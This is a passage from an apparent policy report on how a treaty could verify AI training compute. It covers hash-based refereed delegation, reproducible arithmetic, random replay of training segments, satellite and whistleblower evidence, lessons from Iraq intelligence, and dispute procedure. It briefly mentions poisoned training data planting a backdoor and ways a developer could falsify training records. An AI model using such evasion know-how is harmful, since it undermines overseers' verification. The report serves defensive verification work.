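Refereed delegation is a protocol by which a referee with little computing power finds which of two conflicting computations is wrong. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed it for ordinary computer programs, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to AI training. If two parties start from the same checkpoint and finish with different models, there must be a first step at which their results differ. The referee only has to find that step and check a small part of it:

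1. Each party divides the run into equal intervals and sends the referee a hash of its checkpoint at the end of each one.
2. The referee finds the first interval for which the parties agree on the starting hash but not on the ending hash.
3. Both parties re-run that interval from the checkpoint they agree on and send hashes from points within it.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the interval is a single training step.
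5. Each party lists every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, with hashes of its inputs and outputs.
6. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ and decides who got it wrong.

Suppose a run has a million steps and the parties send 20 hashes in each round. They need five rounds to reach a single step:

| Round | Length of disputed interval | Steps between hashes | Steps each party re-runs |
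|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | None, if it saved checkpoints during the run |
| 2 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 125 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 125 | 6 or 7 | 125 |
| 5 | 6 or 7 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Each party re-runs about 52,600 steps, or 5.3% of the run. More rounds would hardly change this share, because each round covers a twentieth of the previous one, and the total always stays below 6%. Some versions of the protocol halve the interval each time, which would take 20 rounds. The messages are tiny, since a standard hash is 32 bytes long.

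The parties could re-run less by saving more checkpoints. With 100 per round, the share they re-run falls to about 1%, but the checkpoints take up more storage. If each checkpoint stores the invented model's 400 billion parameters and two running averages per parameter as 32-bit numbers, it takes up 4.8 terabytes. At that size, 20 checkpoints need 96 terabytes and 100 need 480.

The referee needs much less computation to check a single operation than to repeat a whole training step. If the invented run took a million steps, each step processed 33 million tokens and needed about 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP. One of the cluster's chips, running at 40% of its peak rate, would take more than two days to repeat one step, even if its memory were large enough. Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operation needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The largest operation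 in most language models can also be split into pieces that each fit in a few dozen megabytes of memory.

The referee can often settle the dispute without calculating anything. If the two lists differ on an operation, the referee can look up which one the agreed model contains. If they differ on an input, the referee can trace it back to the agreed checkpoint or to an earlier operation whose output both parties accepted. The referee recomputes an operation only when the parties agree on the operation and its inputs but disagree on the output. A party cannot invent a new list of operations to suit the dispute, because the hash it gave for the checkpoint already depends on its original list.

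If at least one party is honest, the referee will accept that party's result. If both are dishonest, the referee will prove one of them wrong but accept the other's false result. Two parties can also make the same mistake without colluding, for instance because they use the same data centre. A treaty should therefore treat the winner's figure only as the better supported of the two, unless there is good reason to think one party was honest.

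Both parties must also have run the same program, or be able to run it. In the invented dispute, the cloud operator supplied chips but never had the model or the data, and the rival state doesn't have them either, so they cannot send the referee hashes of their own. Refereed delegation therefore cannot directly settle the developer's dispute with either of them, but it becomes useful once a verifier has re-run part of the work and got a different result.

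### Why honest chips disagree

The protocol depends on honest parties getting identical results, because otherwise their hashes will not match. Ordinary training software does not guarantee this. Computers round almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

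AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently. Some chips also round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. The resulting differences are tiny, but every training step builds on the last, so two chips end up producing models with different parameters. A developer can usually get identical results by repeating a run on the same type of chip. But a verifier with fewer chips than the developer might still combine the chips' results in a different order.

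*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) deals with differences between chips by recording how the developer rounded. In the paper's experiments, the developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits. The chips' results differ only in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes the difference. Occasionally a result is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and the other rounds down. The developer records the direction in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

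With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced exactly the same parameters when training an image model with 23 million parameters and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor had to correct its rounding only about 20 to 25 times per training step. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The method is "optimistic" because it accepts the developer's result unless an auditor challenges it. An auditor who challenges it repeats the training and searches for the first difference, much as in refereed delegation. If the developer refuses to supply a hash in time, it fails the audit.

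The rounding log is too large for a frontier run. For GPT-2, it took at least 18 megabytes for each step of only 512 tokens. At that rate, a run on 33 trillion tokens would need a log of more than a million terabytes, even for a model as small as GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues point out that auditors never use most of the log, so better predictions of which entries matter could shrink it. A dishonest developer might also tamper with the log, though they think this would let the developer choose only among a narrow range of slightly different models.

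### The price of exact replay

Another solution is to make every chip calculate in the same order. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that does this. When it multiplies two matrices, the chip can work on different entries of the result at the same time but must add up the terms of each entry in a fixed order. On an Nvidia A100 chip, training and running a Llama-3.1 model with about a billion parameters took around 60% longer with RepOps than with ordinary software. In their detailed results, training took 67% longer, and 374% longer on an older chip with less memory.

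These tests used one chip at a time and 32-bit numbers, whereas a large run uses thousands of chips and mostly 16-bit or smaller numbers. Gensyn, the company that developed RepOps, has since tried it on a larger run. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.61-billion-parameter language model trained on 400 billion tokens in about four weeks using 48 H100 chips. The run had 80,957 steps, and the company published all the data and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat any step on a single ordinary computer, even one with a different make of chip, and should get exactly the same numbers.

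To achieve this, Donaghy and colleagues also had to fix the order in which the cluster read its data and the order in which the chips combined their results. The single computer then does the work of all 48 chips one after another. Exact replay had already helped during the run. Whenever engineering problems forced a restart from an earlier checkpoint, the team compared hashes for the repeated steps to confirm that the run had resumed correctly.

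The overhead was much higher than 60%. Training took about five times as long as with ordinary, well-optimised 16-bit software on the same 48 chips, and model FLOPs utilisation was around 5%. Even this comparison may be too favourable, because the gap was 6.8-fold on one machine with eight chips and narrowed on the full cluster partly because a slow network held back the ordinary software more. With a fivefold slowdown, the invented 60-day run would take 300 days. Better engineering may remove part of the overhead, since computing hashes alone added about six seconds to each step. All these measurements are the company's own, and states would have to inspect its proprietary library before relying on it.

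By the usual formula, the OPEN-1B run took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a twenty-thousandth of the invented run. But most of its multiplications used 8-bit integers, so a treaty that counted only floating-point operations would leave out much of the computation.

Exact replay may be stricter than a compute treaty needs. Donaghy and colleagues want it because a few altered pieces of training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone can trigger later. An approximate comparison could miss such a change, but the change would hardly affect the amount of compute. A treaty that limits only the amount could therefore accept small differences and let developers train at full speed. *TAO* (2025) proposes a protocol that sets an acceptable range of error for each operation and, if a result falls outside that range, narrows the dispute to a single operation. Researchers would still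 need to show that a tolerance suitable for 40,000 chips is tight enough to catch false records.

### Cryptographic proofs

In principle, a developer could avoid replay by giving the verifier a mathematical proof that it ran the declared program correctly. A zero-knowledge proof would do this without revealing the model or the data. The verifier would not have to trust an auditor or repeat any training, but according to Arun and colleagues, producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running the original program. At that rate, proving the invented run on the same cluster would take more than 1,600 years.

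Proving training steps is slow even for small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition model. At that rate, proving a million steps one after another would take about 28 years. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 to 31 seconds per step, but only for fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters.

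Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step of a large language model's training with current techniques. In their simpler scheme, the developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the model performs on them. Proving the operations that their prototype covers takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. However, the proof would be the same whether the model had taken 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP to train, so in a dispute about compute it could at most help to confirm the model's size.

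### Checking random segments

A verifier that cannot repeat a whole run can repeat a random sample of its segments. If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, as with the gateway's random checks of network traffic. If 5% of the segments are misreported, checking 59 gives at least a 95% chance of finding one, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

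| Share of segments misreported | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the invented developer's million steps are divided into 10,000 segments of 100 steps each, repeating 59 segments (0.6% of the run) takes about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A facility with 1,000 of the same chips, running at 40% utilisation, could do this in two weeks.

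The developer must commit to its checkpoints by lodging hashes during the run, before it learns which segments the verifier will pick. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee replays randomly chosen intervals only after the developer has committed to the endpoints. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) take their random numbers from a public source that does not yet exist at the time of the commitment, so neither side can predict or choose the sample.

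Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether replay is necessary by training three types of small neural network and submitting honest and falsified records. Statistical checks on how the parameters changed could detect some kinds of tampering, but they could not distinguish a real run from a wholly invented one whose records contained genuine statistics. Replay caught the invented segments about as often as the formula predicts. The full system rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. These error rates may not carry over to the model in the hypothetical dispute, which has almost a million times as many parameters as the largest network tested, at 500,000.

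Storage is another obstacle at that scale, since keeping all 10,000 checkpoints of the invented run would take 48,000 terabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this by drawing part of the sample at regular intervals during training, so that the developer can then delete the checkpoints the verifier did not pick. If this happened after every 100 segments, the invented developer would need to keep only about 1,000 terabytes. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that sampling in stages also introduces a weakness.

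Random sampling can detect false records spread throughout a run but works poorly when there are only a few. This matters for compute disputes because a verifier cannot tell from the number of false segments how much compute is missing from the declaration. Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that take little compute and cover every segment. The verifier could look for abrupt jumps in the parameters or check that the model improved at the rate expected for the amount of training.

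A failed replay does not prove that the developer cheated. If an honest segment had a 1% chance of falling outside the tolerance, 45% of honest runs would fail at least one of 59 checks. Refereed delegation could then help, because the verifier has run the same program as the developer and has its own hashes. If both use reproducible arithmetic, comparing two rounds of 20 hashes is enough to narrow the disagreement from a 100-step segment to a single step, and a neutral referee can recompute the disputed operation. The developer would not have to accept the verifier's word, and if the record was wrong, the verifier could show exactly where.

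### What a successful replay leaves open

To replay a segment, a verifier needs the developer's code, parameters and training data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the developer is willing to show the auditor its model. Rival states would have to run the replay in a trusted cluster with enough chips to hold the model. For a frontier model, this could require a much larger facility than analysing sensor readings alone would.

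The verifier must also examine the program itself, because a dishonest developer could write code that gives the expected results without doing the declared training. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of a training program and replacing some standard parts with the verifier's own versions. They also warn that a developer might exaggerate its declared work. This could hide an undeclared run by making the compute accounting appear to balance, though it would not help the developer stay below a threshold.

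Even a genuine record must belong to the right model, because a developer could open a small, honest run to inspection while using a different model that took far more compute. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a check that computes a short summary of the final checkpoint's parameters and looks for the same summary in the signed record of the run. A treaty would also need a way to confirm that the developer's service uses that checkpoint.

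### Replaying the invented run

The hypothetical developer agrees to a replay in a trusted cluster. It had submitted a hash for every 100 steps, and the verifier draws 59 segments at random. All of them match within the agreed tolerance. If 5% or more of the segments had been false, the verifier would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 59 matches. The starting parameters are random, and the tests that need little compute show no jumps anywhere in the run. The final checkpoint is also the model the developer offers to customers.

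While the code runs, the verifier counts 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP per step, leaving out recomputation as the treaty requires. A million steps come to 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which supports the developer's declaration of 8.0 × 10^25. The verifier can also see what fraction of each forward pass the software repeats and compare it with the sensor readings, which imply between about a quarter and three-fifths.

The result is still 0.4 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP below the range the sensors gave for the cluster. The difference could be measurement error, synthetic data generation on the same chips, or an undeclared job, and replaying the training run cannot show which. The verifier could check the synthetic data generation separately by repeating a random portion of it. But the developer kept only one in ten of the generated outputs, so the verifier has nothing to compare the rest with unless the developer also kept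 records of them.

The replay does not rule out the rival state's claim of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP either. That claim would be true only if the developer had used about another 7 × 10^25 FLOP, most of it on chips outside this cluster, and the verifier has no checkpoints from any such run.

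## Using evidence from outside the reporting chain

In the invented dispute, neither the replay nor the sensors could reveal undeclared training at another site. To look for such training, a verifier must start with evidence that no reporting party supplied, such as satellite photographs, electricity and trade records, statements by employees, or a tip from an intelligence service. Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own monitoring from outside another state's territory.

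### From a photograph to a number of chips

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands beside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use this equipment to estimate computing power. They recognise an AI data centre by its combination of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Then they count the cooling units and measure the fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Two divisions follow:

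power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip, including its share of the other equipment

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The "other equipment" in the second formula is mainly processors, memory and networking, and it roughly doubles the power per chip. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), an entry on a data centre in Memphis, lists 139 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 of them, or 1.39 kilowatts each.

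Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 MW usually means something between 71 and 140 MW. In one of its closer matches, the researchers counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit document implied. However, they had tuned their model using this kind of reference data, so a close match is weaker evidence than it would be for a new site. They also once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 GW. They noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of its size, so they might have missed a smaller error.

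Photographs do not show the type of chip, so unless the owner has disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was acquiring about three months earlier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that some water-cooled chillers are indoors, as are many substations in hot countries. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from images. The report acknowledges that satellites cannot observe indoor hardware, and defends their use only for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity.

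Estimates need more assumptions when a company publishes little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW, with computing power equal to that of 81,000 H100 chips. The researchers decided which buildings were operating from colour smears over turning fans, water vapour above the towers and, in one case, parked cars. The building judged by its parked cars still had a crane over it on 5 March 2026, and the next entry, for 12 May, lists it as operational. Its start date could be wrong by up to 68 days, which is longer than the invented training run.

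### What later disclosures confirmed

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which it said had more than 300 MW and 220,000 chips. Epoch AI had estimated 340 MW and about 230,000 chips. The figures agree well, but Epoch AI's earlier chip counts came partly from posts by Elon Musk, whose company owns the site. Its power figures for 2024 and early 2025 also work out to the same 1.39 kilowatts per chip, so it probably calculated them from the chip counts. The comparison therefore tests the owner's statements at least as much as the satellite method.

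Colossus 2, a newer site nearby, gives a better test because the images contradicted the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, satellite imagery in January 2026 suggested only 350 MW of cooling. By June the site had grown, and Epoch AI put it at 830 MW or more based on a stock-market filing. The cooling equipment implied about 850 MW and the power turbines about 900 MW. Three estimates within 10% of each other are much more convincing than any one of them, although the filing came from the owner.

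Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at about 946 MW in November, less than the 1,037 MW at an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses. With an error factor of 1.4, either site could be the larger one.

### Electricity, customs and sales records

A utility's meter can measure a customer's electricity use to within a few per cent, but it doesn't show what the electricity is used for. Data centres draw a large, steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines, some drawing up to 500 MW. Utility records can also completely miss a data centre that doesn't draw power from the grid. Colossus 2 is one of the largest AI data centres in the world, but according to Cleanview, which tracks power projects, it had no utility power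 in mid-May 2026 and ran on an estimated 59 gas turbines.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a site's total energy use could approximate its FLOP reasonably well, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Even this looks optimistic, because energy per operation varied more than twentyfold in later measurements on A100 chips.

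Wasil and colleagues would also search customs data for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared sites need. Banks could report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. Such records can give exact quantities, but a chip that crossed a border may since have been resold, broken or left in a warehouse.

Many chips could be hidden within the worldwide totals. In the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 4.5 million frontier AI chips have no identified owner, including 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole. They think further work could trace most of these, leaving around a million untraced. At the speed of the invented chips and 40% utilisation, about 48,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 60 days, so a million could do 20 such runs at once.

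Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes estimates of how much computing power five leading AI developers use. The estimates are based on the companies' own power disclosures where possible, and otherwise on financial filings and analysts' figures. A verifier could compare a company's estimate with the total that company has declared. But the estimates combine research, training and inference, so they cannot show the size of any one run.

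### Finding a site and counting its work

Nearly all this evidence concerns capacity. Epoch AI warns that its ranking does not show how much power a site actually draws, and that one site can run many jobs for several users. Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 8-bit operations in about 13 hours at full speed. Even knowing its exact capacity would therefore be almost no help in determining whether a particular training run had crossed the invented threshold.

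The same evidence is much more useful for checking completeness, where the verifier only has to learn whether an undeclared site exists. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody is trying to hide them. In a test they cite, Joshua Clymer's software recognised every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of the invented chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a run at a single site too small to find would probably take most of a year. But if a state deliberately hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, and 100,000 chips could reach the threshold in a month.

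A developer can also spread training over many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, found that its draft treaty had not dealt adequately with this. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a tighter definition of the clusters that owners must register, an initial count of existing chips, protection for whistleblowers and inspections of suspect sites. MIRI thinks a large network of this kind is very unlikely to stay secret. That conclusion rests on a simulation of training costs and on judgement about people, since nobody has tried to find such a network.

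Catalogues of known sites have become more complete, but a site's absence from them still proves little. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. (The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten give is a share of chips, from an earlier edition.)

Published models offer another check on whether all training runs were declared. A capable new model that matches no declared run is a reason to ask where its developer trained it. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can count the parameters exactly, but the weights do not show how many training tokens the developer used. To apply the architecture-based formula, outsiders have to trust the developer's token count, as they did for DeepSeek-V3. If the developer discloses neither number, outsiders have to guess both.

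### Employees as witnesses

A large training run involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists leave out many others, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% for 20 people. Real employees do not decide independently, and a company that wanted to cheat would choose the people involved carefully. Automation also reduces the number of people who need to know.

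A whistleblower can supply information that satellites can't, such as the number of tokens, the name of a second site or the reason for a gap in the logs. But engineers can recognise a false declaration only if they know its contents. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees read some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet the verifier regularly in person, which would make it harder for a state to cut off contact.

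Rewards may encourage people to come forward. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of the sanctions that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which the bank Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million and three whistleblowers shared $83 million. Large rewards could also attract false reports. Even an honest engineer may see only part of a run or not know which operations the treaty counts. A verifier should therefore ask for documents and job numbers that it can compare with the lodged hashes.

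In interviews, the verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies between their answers. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list to protect trade secrets. They think both methods could start sooner than most technical monitoring, but that it is unclear how reliable the methods are, because this depends on how loyal the people involved are and how well they lie.

### National claims about Iraq

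States can also steal documents, intercept messages and recruit informants, and none of this needs the suspected party's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. But other states cannot easily check such information, and the accuser may have its own reasons for offering it.

In August 2002 US Vice President Dick Cheney said there was no doubt that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In a September dossier, the British government claimed that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. In October a US National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Specialists at the US Department of Energy doubted one important piece of evidence, the claim that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented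 the case to the UN Security Council, using satellite photographs, intercepted conversations and informants' accounts of mobile biological laboratories.

UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. Their commission, under Hans Blix, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it withdrew in March. It found no stockpiles or active weapons programmes of the kind the United States had described. Blix told the Council that the movement of munitions in one of Powell's examples could just as easily have been routine. On 7 March the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that the documents behind the uranium claim were not authentic, and that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

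The inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq could not account for chemical and biological material from before 1991. Blix warned against concluding that this material still existed, though he did not rule it out. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. Their search team, the Iraq Survey Group, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The team found only old, abandoned munitions. Much of the story about mobile laboratories had come from one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing it.

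An accuser with an obvious motive can still be right. In August 2002, an exiled group that wanted to overthrow the Iranian government revealed a secret nuclear site near Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and found a uranium enrichment plant under construction. A verifier that refused all information from hostile sources would have ignored the tip.

### Rules for admitting intelligence

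How far an accusation should count depends on how often the accuser makes one when nothing is wrong. Suppose 5% of comparable declarations conceal an undeclared run, and a rival state makes an accusation in 80% of those cases but also in 20% of the honest ones. The probability that an accusation is correct is:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 17%

The 17% probability is more than three times the original 5%, so the verifier should investigate, but the accusation is still probably wrong. If a second state with the same record makes the accusation independently, the probability rises to 46%. If the second state relies on the same informant, it stays at 17%. The percentages in this example are guesses, so a verifier should record how each state's accusations turn out and use those results instead.

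A treaty could require an accuser to show the verifier where its information came from, in confidence if necessary. The accuser should hand over the original material, because the IAEA could do little while it knew only the claim about uranium but exposed the documents as forgeries soon after obtaining them. The accuser should also separate observations from inferences and disclose any serious dissent among its own analysts.

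Intelligence alone could justify asking a question or requesting a site inspection, but a finding should also require at least one piece of evidence that the verifier obtained itself and the accuser does not control. Reports should count as separate only if they have separate origins. Curveball's claims about Iraqi biological weapons, for example, would have failed both tests.

The accused party must be told the place, the dates and the alleged activity so that it can answer, though the accuser can withhold an informant's name or the resolution of its satellites. If revealing the place and dates would expose the source, the verifier could use the tip to decide where to look but should give it no weight in a finding. A party's failure to explain a gap in its records should not count as proof that it is hiding something. Iraq, for example, destroyed weapons but couldn't fully document their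 destruction. The treaty could make poor record-keeping a separate, punishable breach.

### The rival state's estimate, taken apart

In the invented dispute, the rival state now hands over its working. Satellite images showed cooling for about 60 MW of computing equipment. At roughly 1.39 kilowatts per chip, this implied 43,000 chips. The rival also assumed that the run lasted 75 days, the period over which its images showed the fans turning, and that utilisation was 54%:

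43,000 × 75 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 54% = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The verifier replaces these assumptions one at a time with the operator's chip count, the operator's dates and the utilisation measured by the sensors, excluding recomputation.

| | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's estimate | 43,000 | 75 | 54% | 1.50 × 10^26 |
| With the operator's chips | 40,000 | 75 | 54% | 1.40 × 10^26 |
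| With the operator's days | 40,000 | 60 | 54% | 1.12 × 10^26 |
| With the measured utilisation | 40,000 | 60 | 40% to 44% | 8.3 to 9.1 × 10^25 |

The rival's chip count, estimated from the cooling equipment, was only 7.5% too high. The number of days was 25% too high, perhaps because the fans also ran during testing before the run and other work afterwards. The utilisation figure was 23% to 35% too high, and no photograph could have corrected it. None of these assumptions was absurd, but all were too high, so together they made the total 65% to 81% too high. The calculation does not show whether the rival chose them in bad faith.

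The rival's accusation would have been much weaker if it had stated its uncertainty. With an error factor of 1.4 on the power and utilisation of 20% to 60%, its 75-day estimate would have ranged from 4.0 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That range extends well above and below the treaty's limit and includes the developer's declared 8.0 × 10^25.

The rival's claim had seemed to require about 7 × 10^25 FLOP on chips outside this cluster. But the rival's calculation covers only this one building, so the verifier has no evidence of a second site, though it has not ruled one out. If the rival still suspects a second site, it will have to name a place and dates.

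## Conducting the dispute, from first query to finding

In the invented dispute, the verifier now has sensor readings, a replay of 59 segments and a corrected version of the rival state's estimate, but nobody has ruled on this evidence. The parties need a procedure, agreed before they knew whom it would help, for turning the evidence into a finding, which is a formal conclusion about the facts. Researchers have written much less about such procedures than about sensors and chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, divide an AI agreement into its rules, the institution that settles disputes and the technical mechanisms, and study only the mechanisms. Most experience with such procedures comes from treaties on other subjects.

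The invented treaty might arrange the steps like this:

| Step | What the treaty has to settle in advance | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Whether any state may ask, or only the verifier | 5 days to answer |
| Exchange of raw records | Whether the other party sees them, or only the verifier | 5 days |
| Joint recalculation | Whether terms that both sides accept stay closed | 5 days |
| Focused measurement | Who pays for it | 30 days |
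| Managed access | Who chooses the inspectors and what they may see | 3 days to admit them |
| Technical panel | Whether it may order new tests | 14 days |
| Written finding | How much of it becomes public | 7 days |
| Correction of the record | Whether it affects past duties | 3 days |
| Reopening | What counts as new evidence | Up to 5 years later |

The time limits up to the correction add up to 72 days, longer than the disputed run itself.

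### From query to joint recalculation

MIRI's draft treaty (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025) gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a query and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. MIRI chose the shorter limit because digital developments spread quickly. It also hopes that states will wait for a ruling before acting alone, since its draft permits sabotage and military strikes against AI hardware as a last resort. Five days is enough to explain a figure when the records are at hand, but may be too short to find the cause of a mistake. A treaty could accept an interim answer that gives a date for the full one.

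Once the query arrives, the developer and the operator should also have to keep every log and checkpoint of the run. Anyone with access can delete a checkpoint in minutes, whereas uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later. The hashes that the developer and the operator filed earlier would show that a log is missing, but could not restore its contents.

Both sides should then hand over their raw records at the same time, so that neither can adjust its account to fit the other's. The records can go to the verifier alone, because neither side needs to see the other's private details, such as how many tokens the developer used or who the operator's other customers are.

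In a joint recalculation, analysts from both sides put these records into the same formula, one term at a time, and list the terms on which they agree. In the invented dispute, this leaves only utilisation open, including which operations it counts. The agreed terms should stay closed unless new evidence appears. Otherwise, a party losing the argument about utilisation could start a new one about the number of chips.

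Many disputes would probably end here. The IAEA noted in a statement on North Korea that reporting errors are common and that closer investigation normally resolves them.

### Escalating when the evidence stays ambiguous

If the recalculation leaves a gap, the verifier has to decide how strongly to respond. Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, in order of severity. The mildest is to request clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from all parties, which several arms-control treaties have used.

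The next step is a focused investigation, in which the verifier applies its usual methods more intensively to the suspicious site or run, such as by interviewing more employees or replaying more of the work. This produces either clearer evidence of a violation or a good reason to doubt that one happened. The burden of an investigation also gives developers a reason to keep good records. In the invented dispute, replaying 299 segments instead of 59 would let the verifier detect misreporting in as little as 1% of the run. But at the same 1,000-chip facility, this would take about ten weeks instead of two, far beyond the 30-day limit.

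After that, Baker and colleagues suggest more intrusive verification. A test that normally returns only yes or no could release more detail, and more people could examine the declarations, starting with the developer's own staff. At the extreme, the verifier would read the developer's code, and the developer would lose the confidentiality the system was supposed to protect.

In an emergency, the verifier could demand that a party switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This precautionary pause would stop any violation on the declared clusters, but Baker and colleagues warn of a high economic cost. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical cluster costs $1.9 million a day, so a pause for the whole 72-day procedure would waste about $138 million. The developer would also fall behind its competitors, giving them a motive to make accusations.

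A pause makes sense only when a suspected run is still under way and completing it would cause irreversible harm. It would be useless in the hypothetical dispute, because the run has finished and any hidden cluster would keep working. A treaty could limit each pause to a few days, renewable only on new evidence, and require accusers to pay compensation if they withheld information that would have cleared the developer.

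The most severe response is a partial penalty, or one imposed with some probability. Baker and colleagues suggest it to deter a party from spreading a serious violation over several ambiguous incidents. But it punishes a party whose guilt nobody has established. Penalizing something the verifier can prove, such as missing records, would have some of the same deterrent effect without that injustice.

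### Managed access and the Iranian deadline

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the question. In MIRI's draft, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of an approved request. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected state and the accuser must accept the inspectors. This keeps out suspected spies, but a state could reject one name after another, so the draft provides for lists of inspectors approved in advance. It also caps these inspections at 20 a year in each state.

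Avellar and Grunewald say the company should upload the relevant documents before inspectors visit to check chips. On arrival, the inspectors should compare the credentials of the company's representatives with details submitted beforehand. (In a US smuggling case, one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm.) The inspectors then photograph the equipment, recording the time and place in each image.

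An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal on security policy, sets a stricter condition, which it calls "filterability". The inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, without trusting their promise to ignore everything else. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this can be done for frontier computing when the opponent is a state.

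However well the parties design an inspection, a state can weaken it by arguing about access until the evidence has gone. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to prevent this. The UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016) contains the text, which promises "speedy resolution of IAEA access concerns" for 15 years. An annex gives the timetable for undeclared sites:

1. The IAEA tells Iran the basis for its concern and asks for an explanation.
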